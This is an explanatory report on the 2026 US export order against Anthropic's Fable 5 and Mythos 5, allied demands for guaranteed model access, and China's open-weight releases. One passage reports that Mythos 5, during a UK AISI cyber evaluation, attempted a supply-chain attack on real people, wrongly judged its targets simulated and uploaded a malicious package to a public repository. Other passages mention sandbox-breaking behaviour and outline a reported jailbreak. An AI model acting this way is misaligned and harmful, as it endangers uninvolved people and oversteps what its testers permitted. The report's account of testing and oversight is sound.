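Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with computing power for testing them. It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others it began drafting a common scale for judging a jailbreak by four criteria:

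- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily somebody else could find it

Until companies and officials agree on such a scale, a government has no settled standard for deciding when a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

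The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises controls on technology and other items for national security reasons, and the Commerce Department sets out the details in its Export Administration Regulations. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a tool in those regulations by which BIS privately tells a company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement binds the company at once, without a published draft or a public comment period.

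BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The June order was new in its breadth, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), because it covered every foreign national anywhere. The letter also did not go through the multi-department review that an ordinary licence application receives. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no such review was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

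#### The provisions that Lutnick cited

One of the two provisions he cited, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thinks that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for finding such a risk. But it knows of no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person regardless of country. A risk that Russian intelligence might use Fable 5 does not obviously justify requiring a licence for a civilian in Canada.

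The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked whether the department had completed the section's required interagency and public notice process before using it. They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard.

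#### Deemed exports and releases

US export regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The rule is usually meant to stop foreign engineers from learning how to make a controlled product while working in an American laboratory, but it also fits a foreign Anthropic employee who handles Fable 5's weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considers the weights the clearest case for export control, but warns that barring foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

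An ordinary user, by contrast, sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not alone count as a release. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled person can sometimes recover the source code from it.

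BIS's record is a further difficulty for the government. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as the customer received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes how the bureau departed from its earlier advice in a November rule on renting computing power.

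The government's best reply is probably that access can gradually transfer the technology itself through distillation. But the distillation that Anthropic has complained of took huge numbers of exchanges. The risk is therefore a good reason to control bulk access by suspected rivals, but it hardly justifies treating every answer to every foreigner as a release.

Rozenshtein suggests another argument, which does not depend on a release of the model. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. A model's instructions for building such an attack might qualify as technology. Most answers would not, so a ban on all foreign access would still require proof that Anthropic's safeguards failed to stop the dangerous ones. Lutnick also applied his letter to the models as a whole and did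 not specify which controlled items their answers could help produce.

Other laws would not have given the government an easier route either. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute that authorizes them forbids restrictions on "informational materials", a category that arguably includes a model's answers. The Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect in June 2026, but the administration had stopped enforcing it, and it covered only model weights. The government could probably have defended the order as it applied to weights, but its case was much weaker for hosted access, which nearly all of the affected customers used.

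#### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in a federal court in Washington on 23 June, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company asked the judge to annul the order, arguing that it exceeded the powers Congress had granted in the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

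No court appears to have ruled on the case. The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, so there was little left for a judge to annul. Whether hosted access to a model counts as an export is therefore unsettled, and the Commerce Department could rely on the same theory again.

### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described export controls as a last resort. Kessler told Congress that the decision followed the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would neither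 confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand.

Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. After further tests, it reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including one Chinese model, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a single flaw.

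If those results are right, foreign attackers could get most of what the order denied them from other sources. But Anthropic chose the tests and had an interest in the answer. Officials also had reason to worry about even a narrow jailbreak, because Fable 5 contained the same model as Mythos 5 and only its safeguards kept the public from using much greater hacking abilities.

Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the order. In February the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was still in court fighting its exclusion from Pentagon work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out on the day of the order that one part of the government now considered Anthropic too dangerous for official use, while another considered its models too dangerous for foreigners. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein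 noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities.

Other facts fit that suspicion less well. The complaint came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with little reason to want its best product withdrawn. The government dropped the controls once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, and by then it had also asked OpenAI to delay a full release. Still, OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order. Sacks attributes the difference to Anthropic's refusal, but Anthropic's statement of 12 June does not mention any earlier request to withdraw Fable 5. The government has not published the evaluation on which Kessler said it relied, which makes its motive for treating the companies differently harder to establish.

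Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessments found unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. Anthropic complained that a secret letter offered no such protection, but it did not object to the government having the power to stop a release.

### GPT-5.6 and access by government consent

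On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 began to return, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had shown the models to the government in advance and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. In the announcement, quoted by Mayer Brown, OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and expected wider availability within weeks. Axios reported that the company also said such government reviews were not sustainable. The restriction was temporary, and by late November OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 even on computers inside the United Arab Emirates.

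The government had more influence over the most sensitive models. In July the American broadcaster CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the partner lists for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary". That is consistent with the June executive order, which creates no power to approve releases.

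But a company considering whether to refuse would remember what happened to Fable 5. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The scheme is less voluntary because Kessler can impose export controls and presented them as the alternative to cooperating.

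The government wanted firmer guarantees for its own AI supply. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump also issued in June, instructs the armed forces and the intelligence agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system their personnel depend on, or significantly alter it without the government's approval. Foreign customers of American companies, and most American customers, had no such assurance on 12 June.

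The memorandum also directs agencies to help willing companies protect their most advanced technology, including against distillation. The State Department must develop a strategy for working with allies against threats from foreign AI, partly by sharing American intelligence findings. The public text does not promise allies access to American models or set a rule for exporting them, though the memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

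### The August review framework

The executive order of 2 June had given officials until August to work out how voluntary reviews would operate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House went through the final version with selected companies, which agreed to take part, Fortune (2026) reported. It does not plan to publish the document, so outsiders know the contents mainly from people who attended the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives these main points:

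- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but defines neither term clearly.
- The government reviews a model during a 30-day period before release. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the finished product.
- During the review, the company keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs everyone who uses it.
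- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered, and the tests behind that decision may be classified. A small developer may therefore not know whether its next model is likely to be covered. For foreign governments, the larger uncertainty is whether any of them can be trusted partners and receive models early. This was unclear when the framework was finished.

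Like the Diffusion Rule, the framework leaves out open-weight models, and it expressly places no restrictions on them after release. An American company could therefore publish a model's weights without the review expected before it sold hosted access to the same model. This is hard to reconcile with the security case, because publishing weights, unlike selling hosted access, cannot be reversed.

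Part of the exemption has a practical reason, which is that a voluntary arrangement with American companies cannot bind the Chinese developers that make many of the strongest open-weight models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said of models from Moonshot and Alibaba: "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that leaving out open models could give Chinese companies a boost. Neither point explains why an American open-weight model should be exempt from review before its release.

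A month later, many details were still unsettled. On 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House had not let companies copy or photograph the final document, so they were relying largely on memory. They did not know exactly how to approach the government or who would examine their models. One person familiar with the process summarised the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The framework also had no procedure for companies to report publicly on incidents that a model caused before its release.

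Kessler told Congress in July that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models, but no new export rule for models appears to have followed by early December. BIS's November rule on chips formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That leaves the United States without a standing export control written specifically for AI models. To keep a model from foreign users, officials must either persuade its developer to cooperate or send the developer a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

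## The allies' case for guaranteed access

The June order did not distinguish between allies and rivals. Several allied governments were already asking for the strongest American models to use in cyber defence. After the order, they also wanted an assurance that the United States would not cut them off again.

### Shared networks and sudden cut-offs

Allied countries run much of the same software, and their banks and suppliers exchange data constantly, so a breach in one country can spread to another. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made this point to G7 leaders in June: "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected" (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

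Foreign defenders can also make Americans safer. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. MikroTik released fixes, which protect any customer who installs them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which defends the EU's own institutions, used several frontier models to look for flaws in 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95 per cent.

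Attackers already use AI against allied governments. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that after an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November, millions of benefit claimants still could not use many of its online services on the fifth day.

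Better models alone would not secure these networks. One weakness is slow patching, which European governments can fix without American permission. In an ENISA survey covered by Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026), 45 per cent of the companies that manage IT for other organisations took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems.

The allies also argue for continuity, because a hospital or tax office that has built a service on a hosted model cannot replace the model overnight. French President Emmanuel Macron told reporters at the G7 that wider access was in America's interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, accepted that powerful models might justify safety measures but objected to measures that discriminate against allies. "I would challenge you to find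 a more trusted partner than Europe," he said, according to Bertuzzi in *AI takes centre stage at G7*.

The US government could satisfy one of these demands without the other. It could let ENISA test the strongest hacking model and still reserve the right to cut off every European hospital's access to US models. It could also promise the hospitals uninterrupted access without sharing the hacking model abroad.

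### The risk of adding partners

American officials have mainly defended getting access to new models first. A senior official said in September that the government wanted to review new models, and make sure American systems were secure, before companies shared them with partners. That reasoning would justify delaying partners' access by weeks or months, but not refusing it permanently.

The security argument for limiting the number of partners is that each new one gives spies and criminals more staff, accounts and computers to exploit. Suppose that each organisation has a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10 per cent with ten organisations and 87 per cent with 200, roughly the number in Anthropic's Project Glasswing by June. But adding one more organisation to the 200 raises the risk by only about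 a tenth of a percentage point, so it is hard to object to any single newcomer on these grounds. A foreign government agency may be a more tempting target than the average company, but it may also be better defended.

A partner with hosted access has no weights to leak, and a thief who steals the partner's password can misuse the model only until the provider notices. A thief could also steal the partner's list of unpatched flaws, which might be worth more than the password.

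Accidents can also happen when partners test models. In July, during a cyber evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. But Anthropic's misconfigured tests also let Mythos 5 reach the internet, where it uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. These incidents are a reason to require everyone, including American companies, to use secure testing facilities.

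### What the G7 and NATO summits produced

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, three days after the order. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries discussed wider access with Lutnick. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that their idea was to let "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the most advanced American models. Supporters presented it as a way to stay ahead of China. The German Chancellor, Friedrich Merz, went further and said the technology's potential should be available to all countries, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

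Macron predicted progress within weeks. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* described the talks as exploratory and said nobody had agreed to anything. In their joint statement, the G7 leaders asked finance officials, regulators and security experts to study how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July produced no promise of access either. Stanciuc (2026) had predicted in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that the subject would barely feature officially, although European allies were pressing for access. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, NATO's leaders wrote that they were "adopting powerful AI models" and developing a shared cloud for their armed forces, but they did not say who would be allowed to use which models.

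Allies got more from an OpenAI programme than from either summit. The agency that runs NATO's communications has used up to 300 billion tokens a month through Daybreak, the company's scheme for vetted cyber defenders. By mid-November ENISA, Ukraine's digital ministry and national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland also had access to OpenAI's models, according to Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026). But the White House reportedly approves Daybreak's partner list, so the allies' access still depends on US consent.

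### How the EU got Mythos 5

Anthropic took five months from announcing Mythos in April to giving ENISA access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups asked the Commission to obtain access for the agency. Anthropic offered it late that month, but the two sides argued for months over its type and scope, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The June order interrupted these talks. Foreign access to Mythos remained uncertain even after the government lifted the order, and the Commission confirmed only on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The agency did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

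OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access about a week later, according to the French technology site Clubic. The comparison with Anthropic somewhat favors OpenAI, which launched Astra after the June order had ended and restricted only the model's strongest cyber abilities. Anthropic restricted all of Mythos 5, so it and ENISA had more to negotiate.

The talks over scope had begun before the order, so the government was not responsible for the entire delay. It is unclear how much of the delay after June was due to Anthropic and how much to the White House. Anthropic declined to comment when ENISA received the model.

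The EU also had some legal leverage. On 2 August the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks became enforceable, and the Commission said it would demand access to models where necessary. The Commission did not say whether this influenced Anthropic. It can use this power against a company that wants to sell in Europe, but it cannot make the US government permit an export.

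### How Britain lost early access and regained it

AISI had been one of the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos. In September, Anthropic left it out of pre-release testing for the first time, with Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations had the new model and that it was working with the government to add others at home and abroad.

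A fuller explanation emerged on 24 September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report described in The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026). The government had issued a request, not an order, so the decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 was formally Anthropic's, but the company had good reason to comply after what happened in June.

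The government soon changed its mind. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that AISI would again receive the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that Narayan was confident about the latest models but warned that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

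So far the companies have kept to the new arrangement. AISI tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release on 9 November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It also tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes to solve AISI's hardest simulated cyberattack. The institute had spent five months building that simulation. It had no human defenders, and the model ran without its usual safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do to a well-defended company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still used the findings to warn organisations that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date.

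By early December, Britain had early access to new models from both companies, and the EU's cyber agency had access to some of their strongest. Neither had a public commitment that the US government would let this access continue.

### How a trusted-partner scheme could work

The United States already has a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies early access to models, although The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported widespread confusion about it. A scheme for allies would need rules on who qualifies, what members may do with a model, who monitors them and who can remove them.

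Admitting whole countries would be diplomatically simple, but it would again require checking users' citizenship, which Anthropic could not do in June. Admitting named organisations, as Lutnick's letter of 26 June did, avoids this problem. An allied government could nominate its agencies and critical companies, and the model's developer could then verify them. Eligibility could also depend on whose software an organisation maintains. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Nasscom, India's technology industry association, complained to Anthropic that Project Glasswing had no Indian members even though Indian companies maintain code used worldwide.

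Developers can already permit different uses for different customers. In Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, an organisation's tier determines which security tasks it may carry out with the model. A scheme for allies could let a water company look for flaws in its own code but let only national cyber agencies build working attacks.

Monitoring is harder to agree on. American officials would want the developer to log what partners do, to detect stolen accounts and attempts at distillation. But the logs would also reveal weaknesses in an ally's networks to an American company, and US law can compel that company to hand over data it holds abroad. Customers can encrypt stored files with their own keys, but Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, notes that encryption does not by itself protect data while a service is processing it. Allies would therefore need rules on who may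 read the logs and for what purpose.

Chavez also proposes detailed rules for withdrawing access, which would protect allies only while they kept their own security commitments:

- The US government could cut off a partner only for listed reasons, such as evading sanctions, stealing model weights, a serious security breach or prohibited military use.
- It would normally give notice, name the legal authority it was using and allow time to fix the problem. A faster procedure would exist for narrowly defined emergencies.
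- It would try lesser steps first, such as slowing the service down or supervising a handover to another system.
- AI systems behind essential public services, such as health care, would keep running even after a full cut-off.
- If the concern was a model's abilities and not a particular customer, the government would have to justify the breadth of its restriction and choose the narrowest one that worked.

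The last rule would have applied to the June order. But officials regarded the reported jailbreak as an emergency, so the rule's effect would depend largely on who defines an emergency. If the US government alone decides, it can bypass most of the safeguards when allies need them the most. Outside supervision has a precedent. After newspapers revealed in 2006 that the US Treasury was collecting European banking messages from the SWIFT network, allied governments obtained European oversight of each request.

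### The proposal for an American guarantee

In October 2026 the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, published *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026), which argues that the US government should reassure Europeans by guaranteeing their access to American AI. The EU had asked for such guarantees in the summer, when it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. They were the main request of Roberto Viola, the European Commission's most senior digital official, when he went to Washington to sign. The EU received informal guarantees that membership would not require it to copy American export controls on chips, but none about future access to chips or models.

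Reiners thinks the June order was a hasty reaction to a jailbreak, and that Europeans misread it as an attempt to coerce allies. The record supports him, because the order also cut Americans off from both models and the government lifted it within weeks. This is only partly reassuring, because a European hospital would lose its service whatever the motive.

He also writes that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since the G7. That was a fair description of September, when the White House asked companies to withhold models from AISI, but the government had reversed that request by the time his article appeared on 13 October.

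His commercial argument is sound. The US government would give up little in normal times by offering a guarantee, and allies would have one less reason to build alternatives or turn to Chinese models. But a promise never to cut anyone off would not be credible, since no government would keep it after discovering that a model was helping attackers break into its power grid. A promise to treat approved allied users no worse than American ones would be easier to keep, because the government could still withdraw a model that was too dangerous to offer, as long as Americans lost access too.

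Even a credible guarantee would have two gaps. Like an export licence, it would not oblige a company to supply anyone. ENISA's talks with Anthropic, for example, had stalled over scope before the government intervened. The guarantee might also not outlast the president who gave it. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Chavez proposes testing the terms in individual export deals and later writing them into law, because the powers to cut off allies come from permanent statutes.

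### Building a shared model

Allies could instead build a frontier model together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford University's AI governance initiative, makes this case for "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. Training a model costs the same however many countries use it, so ten countries could split the cost of one model instead of each paying to train its own.

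The partnership would have a few central laboratories and use computers in several member countries. Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff, much as they do at CERN, and would receive rights to use the models in return. A small leadership team would run it with considerable independence, because the consensus procedures of some earlier international projects would be too slow for such a fast-moving field.

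The blueprint projects these costs, in billions of US dollars:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| One leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

The figures are extrapolations based on the assumption that the cost of a training run keeps growing by a factor of 2.4 a year and the cost of a cluster by a factor of 1.9. The two rows overlap because the cost of a run includes a share of the hardware. Split equally among ten countries, the 2028 cluster would cost each about $2 billion, which a rich country could afford.

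The actual cost would be higher, because the training figures exclude researchers' pay and a developer needs many experiments and failed attempts to produce one good model. The blueprint cites a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that a single training run will cost $5–10 billion by 2026, four to nine times its own figure for that year.

The partners would also start far behind the United States. In October 2025 the other G7 countries had computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States. The EU plans five large centres with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the chips would in practice be American. The partnership would therefore make its members less dependent on American models, but they would still need American export licences for hardware.

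The blueprint is more optimistic about talent. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes foreigners who already work for American companies, and the partnership would have to persuade many of them to leave.

The paper argues that even a model somewhat behind the frontier would give the members more leverage in negotiations. According to Reiners, the EU and Canada have already been exploring closer cooperation on AI, partly for that reason.

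### The nuclear precedent

Britain once regained access to American nuclear technology by building its own nuclear weapons. During the Second World War, British scientists worked on the American atomic bomb project under an agreement that Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed in Quebec in 1943. In 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. Congress ended that collaboration with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act), which barred the government from sharing nuclear secrets with any foreign country. Few members of Congress knew about the wartime promises, which existed only as secret agreements between leaders.

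The American fear of leaks turned out to be justified. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, and his exposure in 1950 wrecked talks on renewing cooperation. But Theodore Hall, an American at the same laboratory, had also passed designs to the Soviets, and excluding the British after the war did not undo either leak.

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb. It tested one in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. In July 1958 Congress changed the law to let the United States share weapon design information with allies that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, a condition written with Britain in mind. The two governments signed a sharing agreement the next day, and it is still in force.

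The wording of the 1958 law is strong evidence that building its own capability helps an ally gain access, because Congress made independent progress a condition of sharing. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also contributed, by alarming American leaders and making them keener to pool scientific effort with allies. France tested a bomb in 1960 but received no comparable agreement, so building one was not always enough.

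Britain regained access to American nuclear technology on better terms than before, but it still depended on the United States. After 1958 it adapted American warhead designs, and from the 1960s it bought American missiles for its submarines.

The nuclear comparison is less encouraging on timing. Britain waited twelve years for sharing to resume, and its 1952 bomb was still a formidable weapon in 1958, whereas a frontier model can fall behind within months. A multinational partnership would have to catch up much faster than Britain did and then keep paying to stay close to the frontier. AISI regained its early access in about a month without a British frontier model, but only for testing, and Britain's public services still have no guaranteed access.

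## China's open releases and the limits it is considering

Countries that cannot count on American models can download Chinese ones. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, a day early. K3 had already beaten every rival in blind tests of how well models build the visible parts of websites and apps. The Chinese government, which censors the internet and guards its secrets closely, could have stopped the release. Weeks earlier, officials had reportedly discussed limits on such models with other leading developers.

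### What Beijing gains

China is short of compute. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May that the country had only 5 per cent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. In 2025 China's biggest technology companies invested under $40 billion in AI, against at least $350 billion for the four biggest American ones, according to Cheung and Wang. The Stanford researcher Graham Webster points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that a developer with few chips struggles to serve customers and train its next model at the same time. If it publishes the weights, other people supply the computers to run the model, and programmers around the world improve it at their own expense. This eases the shortage, but the developer still needs chips to train its next model.

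Open models also help Chinese chipmakers. Most AI developers use Nvidia's chips and its CUDA software, which makes switching difficult. Once a popular model's weights are public, any Chinese chipmaker can tune its products to run that model well. Liang thinks Nvidia's advantage is eroding quickly, although he said it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. Helping chipmakers is a weaker reason to publish weights to the whole world, because DeepSeek could give its weights to Huawei privately.

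The argument from independence is open to a similar objection, because it explains why China wants its own models better than it explains why China lets foreigners have them too. Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, two Chinese legal scholars whom Cheung and Wang cite, warn that an institution relying on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the model and may lose the service at any time. A closed Chinese model would keep the data at home, but its owner could still cut off the service. With the weights, government offices, banks and the armed forces can run a model offline and train it on classified data. But Beijing could have companies supply the weights to those users without publishing them.

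The benefits of foreign adoption depend on letting foreigners have the models. Developers have published more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, and Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. Webster suggests that such users may come to view China more favourably and buy more from its cloud companies. Free models also make it harder for American companies to charge high prices, as Yoon argued in March 2025 in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*. The United States cannot easily stop the models from spreading, because its export controls do not cover published weights, even those hosted on an American platform.

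### Why companies publish

The state permits open releases, but companies have mostly decided for themselves whether to make them. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open releases after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the company had realised it could become famous by publishing a model and still earn revenue from hosted access and partnerships.

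Li also cited distrust of Chinese suppliers as a reason for releasing models openly. Potential American customers "just don't accept your API", he said, so Zhipu had to do so to enter that market. Published weights let these customers use the model without the API, though they must still trust the model itself.

Alibaba has less to gain from openness, because its large cloud business has the computers to serve customers and other products to sell them. It kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed while DeepSeek and Moonshot went on publishing. Webster inferred in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that this was a business decision, not a response to government orders, so one company's closed release is poor evidence of a change in state policy. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba published the weights of its top models again and, like Moonshot, sought a share of the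 revenue from outside companies that host them.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Publishing weights costs the Chinese government very little, since foreign users pay for their own computers. China also offers more active help through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based intergovernmental body. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, but no G7 or EU members. The Beijing news site Qianlong reported that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July. WAICO had 38 founding members by November.

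The agreement commits members to cooperate on AI and make it more widely accessible. The Russian business site Klerk.ru lists technology exchanges, joint research and education projects, and help using AI in industry and medicine. President Xi Jinping separately pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, an average of 1,000 a year, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). In October China's Commerce Ministry also promised to make it easier to export technology that WAICO members need for joint projects, though of all these promises, only the training pledge includes a figure.

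It is unclear who will pay for the rest. WAICO does not appear to have published a budget or a formula for dividing its costs among members. China will presumably fund the training it pledged, but no one has publicly promised poor members the chips or electricity they may need to run a model.

WAICO has had little time to deliver anything. On 9 November, the Foreign Ministry announced that China was the first member to ratify the agreement and said the organisation was still being set up, Yicai reported. Members held their first summit in Beijing that month. Iran's delegates proposed a department for AI ethics and called for affordable access to models and computing power, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. There were still no public reports of WAICO itself supplying training, compute or models to any member.

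Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded a decade earlier to finance development. They argue that WAICO's main benefit is access to models and that members already have it. But anyone can download Qwen or K3, including people in non-member countries, and WAICO has not yet given members anything they could not have had without joining.

### Whether Chinese standards follow Chinese models

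Zhang and Xu hope for a larger benefit from China's open models. They argue that countries adopting the models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them, and call this using technology to carry rules. Cheung and Wang report the argument but give no example of a country that changed its rules after adopting a Chinese model.

The argument is most plausible for technical habits. A ministry that has built its software around Qwen can install the next Qwen more easily than it can switch to another model family. Some political norms may also spread with the weights because, according to Webster, Chinese developers build a degree of political discipline into their models before release. But users can retrain an open-weight model, and they don't need Chinese hardware to use it. Zhipu, for example, sells its models through Amazon's cloud service.

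Zhang and Xu's claim is weakest for law. American developers are keen users of Chinese models, yet by July Washington was debating whether to ban open-weight models by country of origin or require labels showing their origin. China has also followed the United States on one important rule. The export controls on AI that it drafted in October used the Biden administration's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. The claim remains a forecast until someone tests it fairly, by comparing the laws of countries that rely heavily on Chinese models with those of similar countries that do not.

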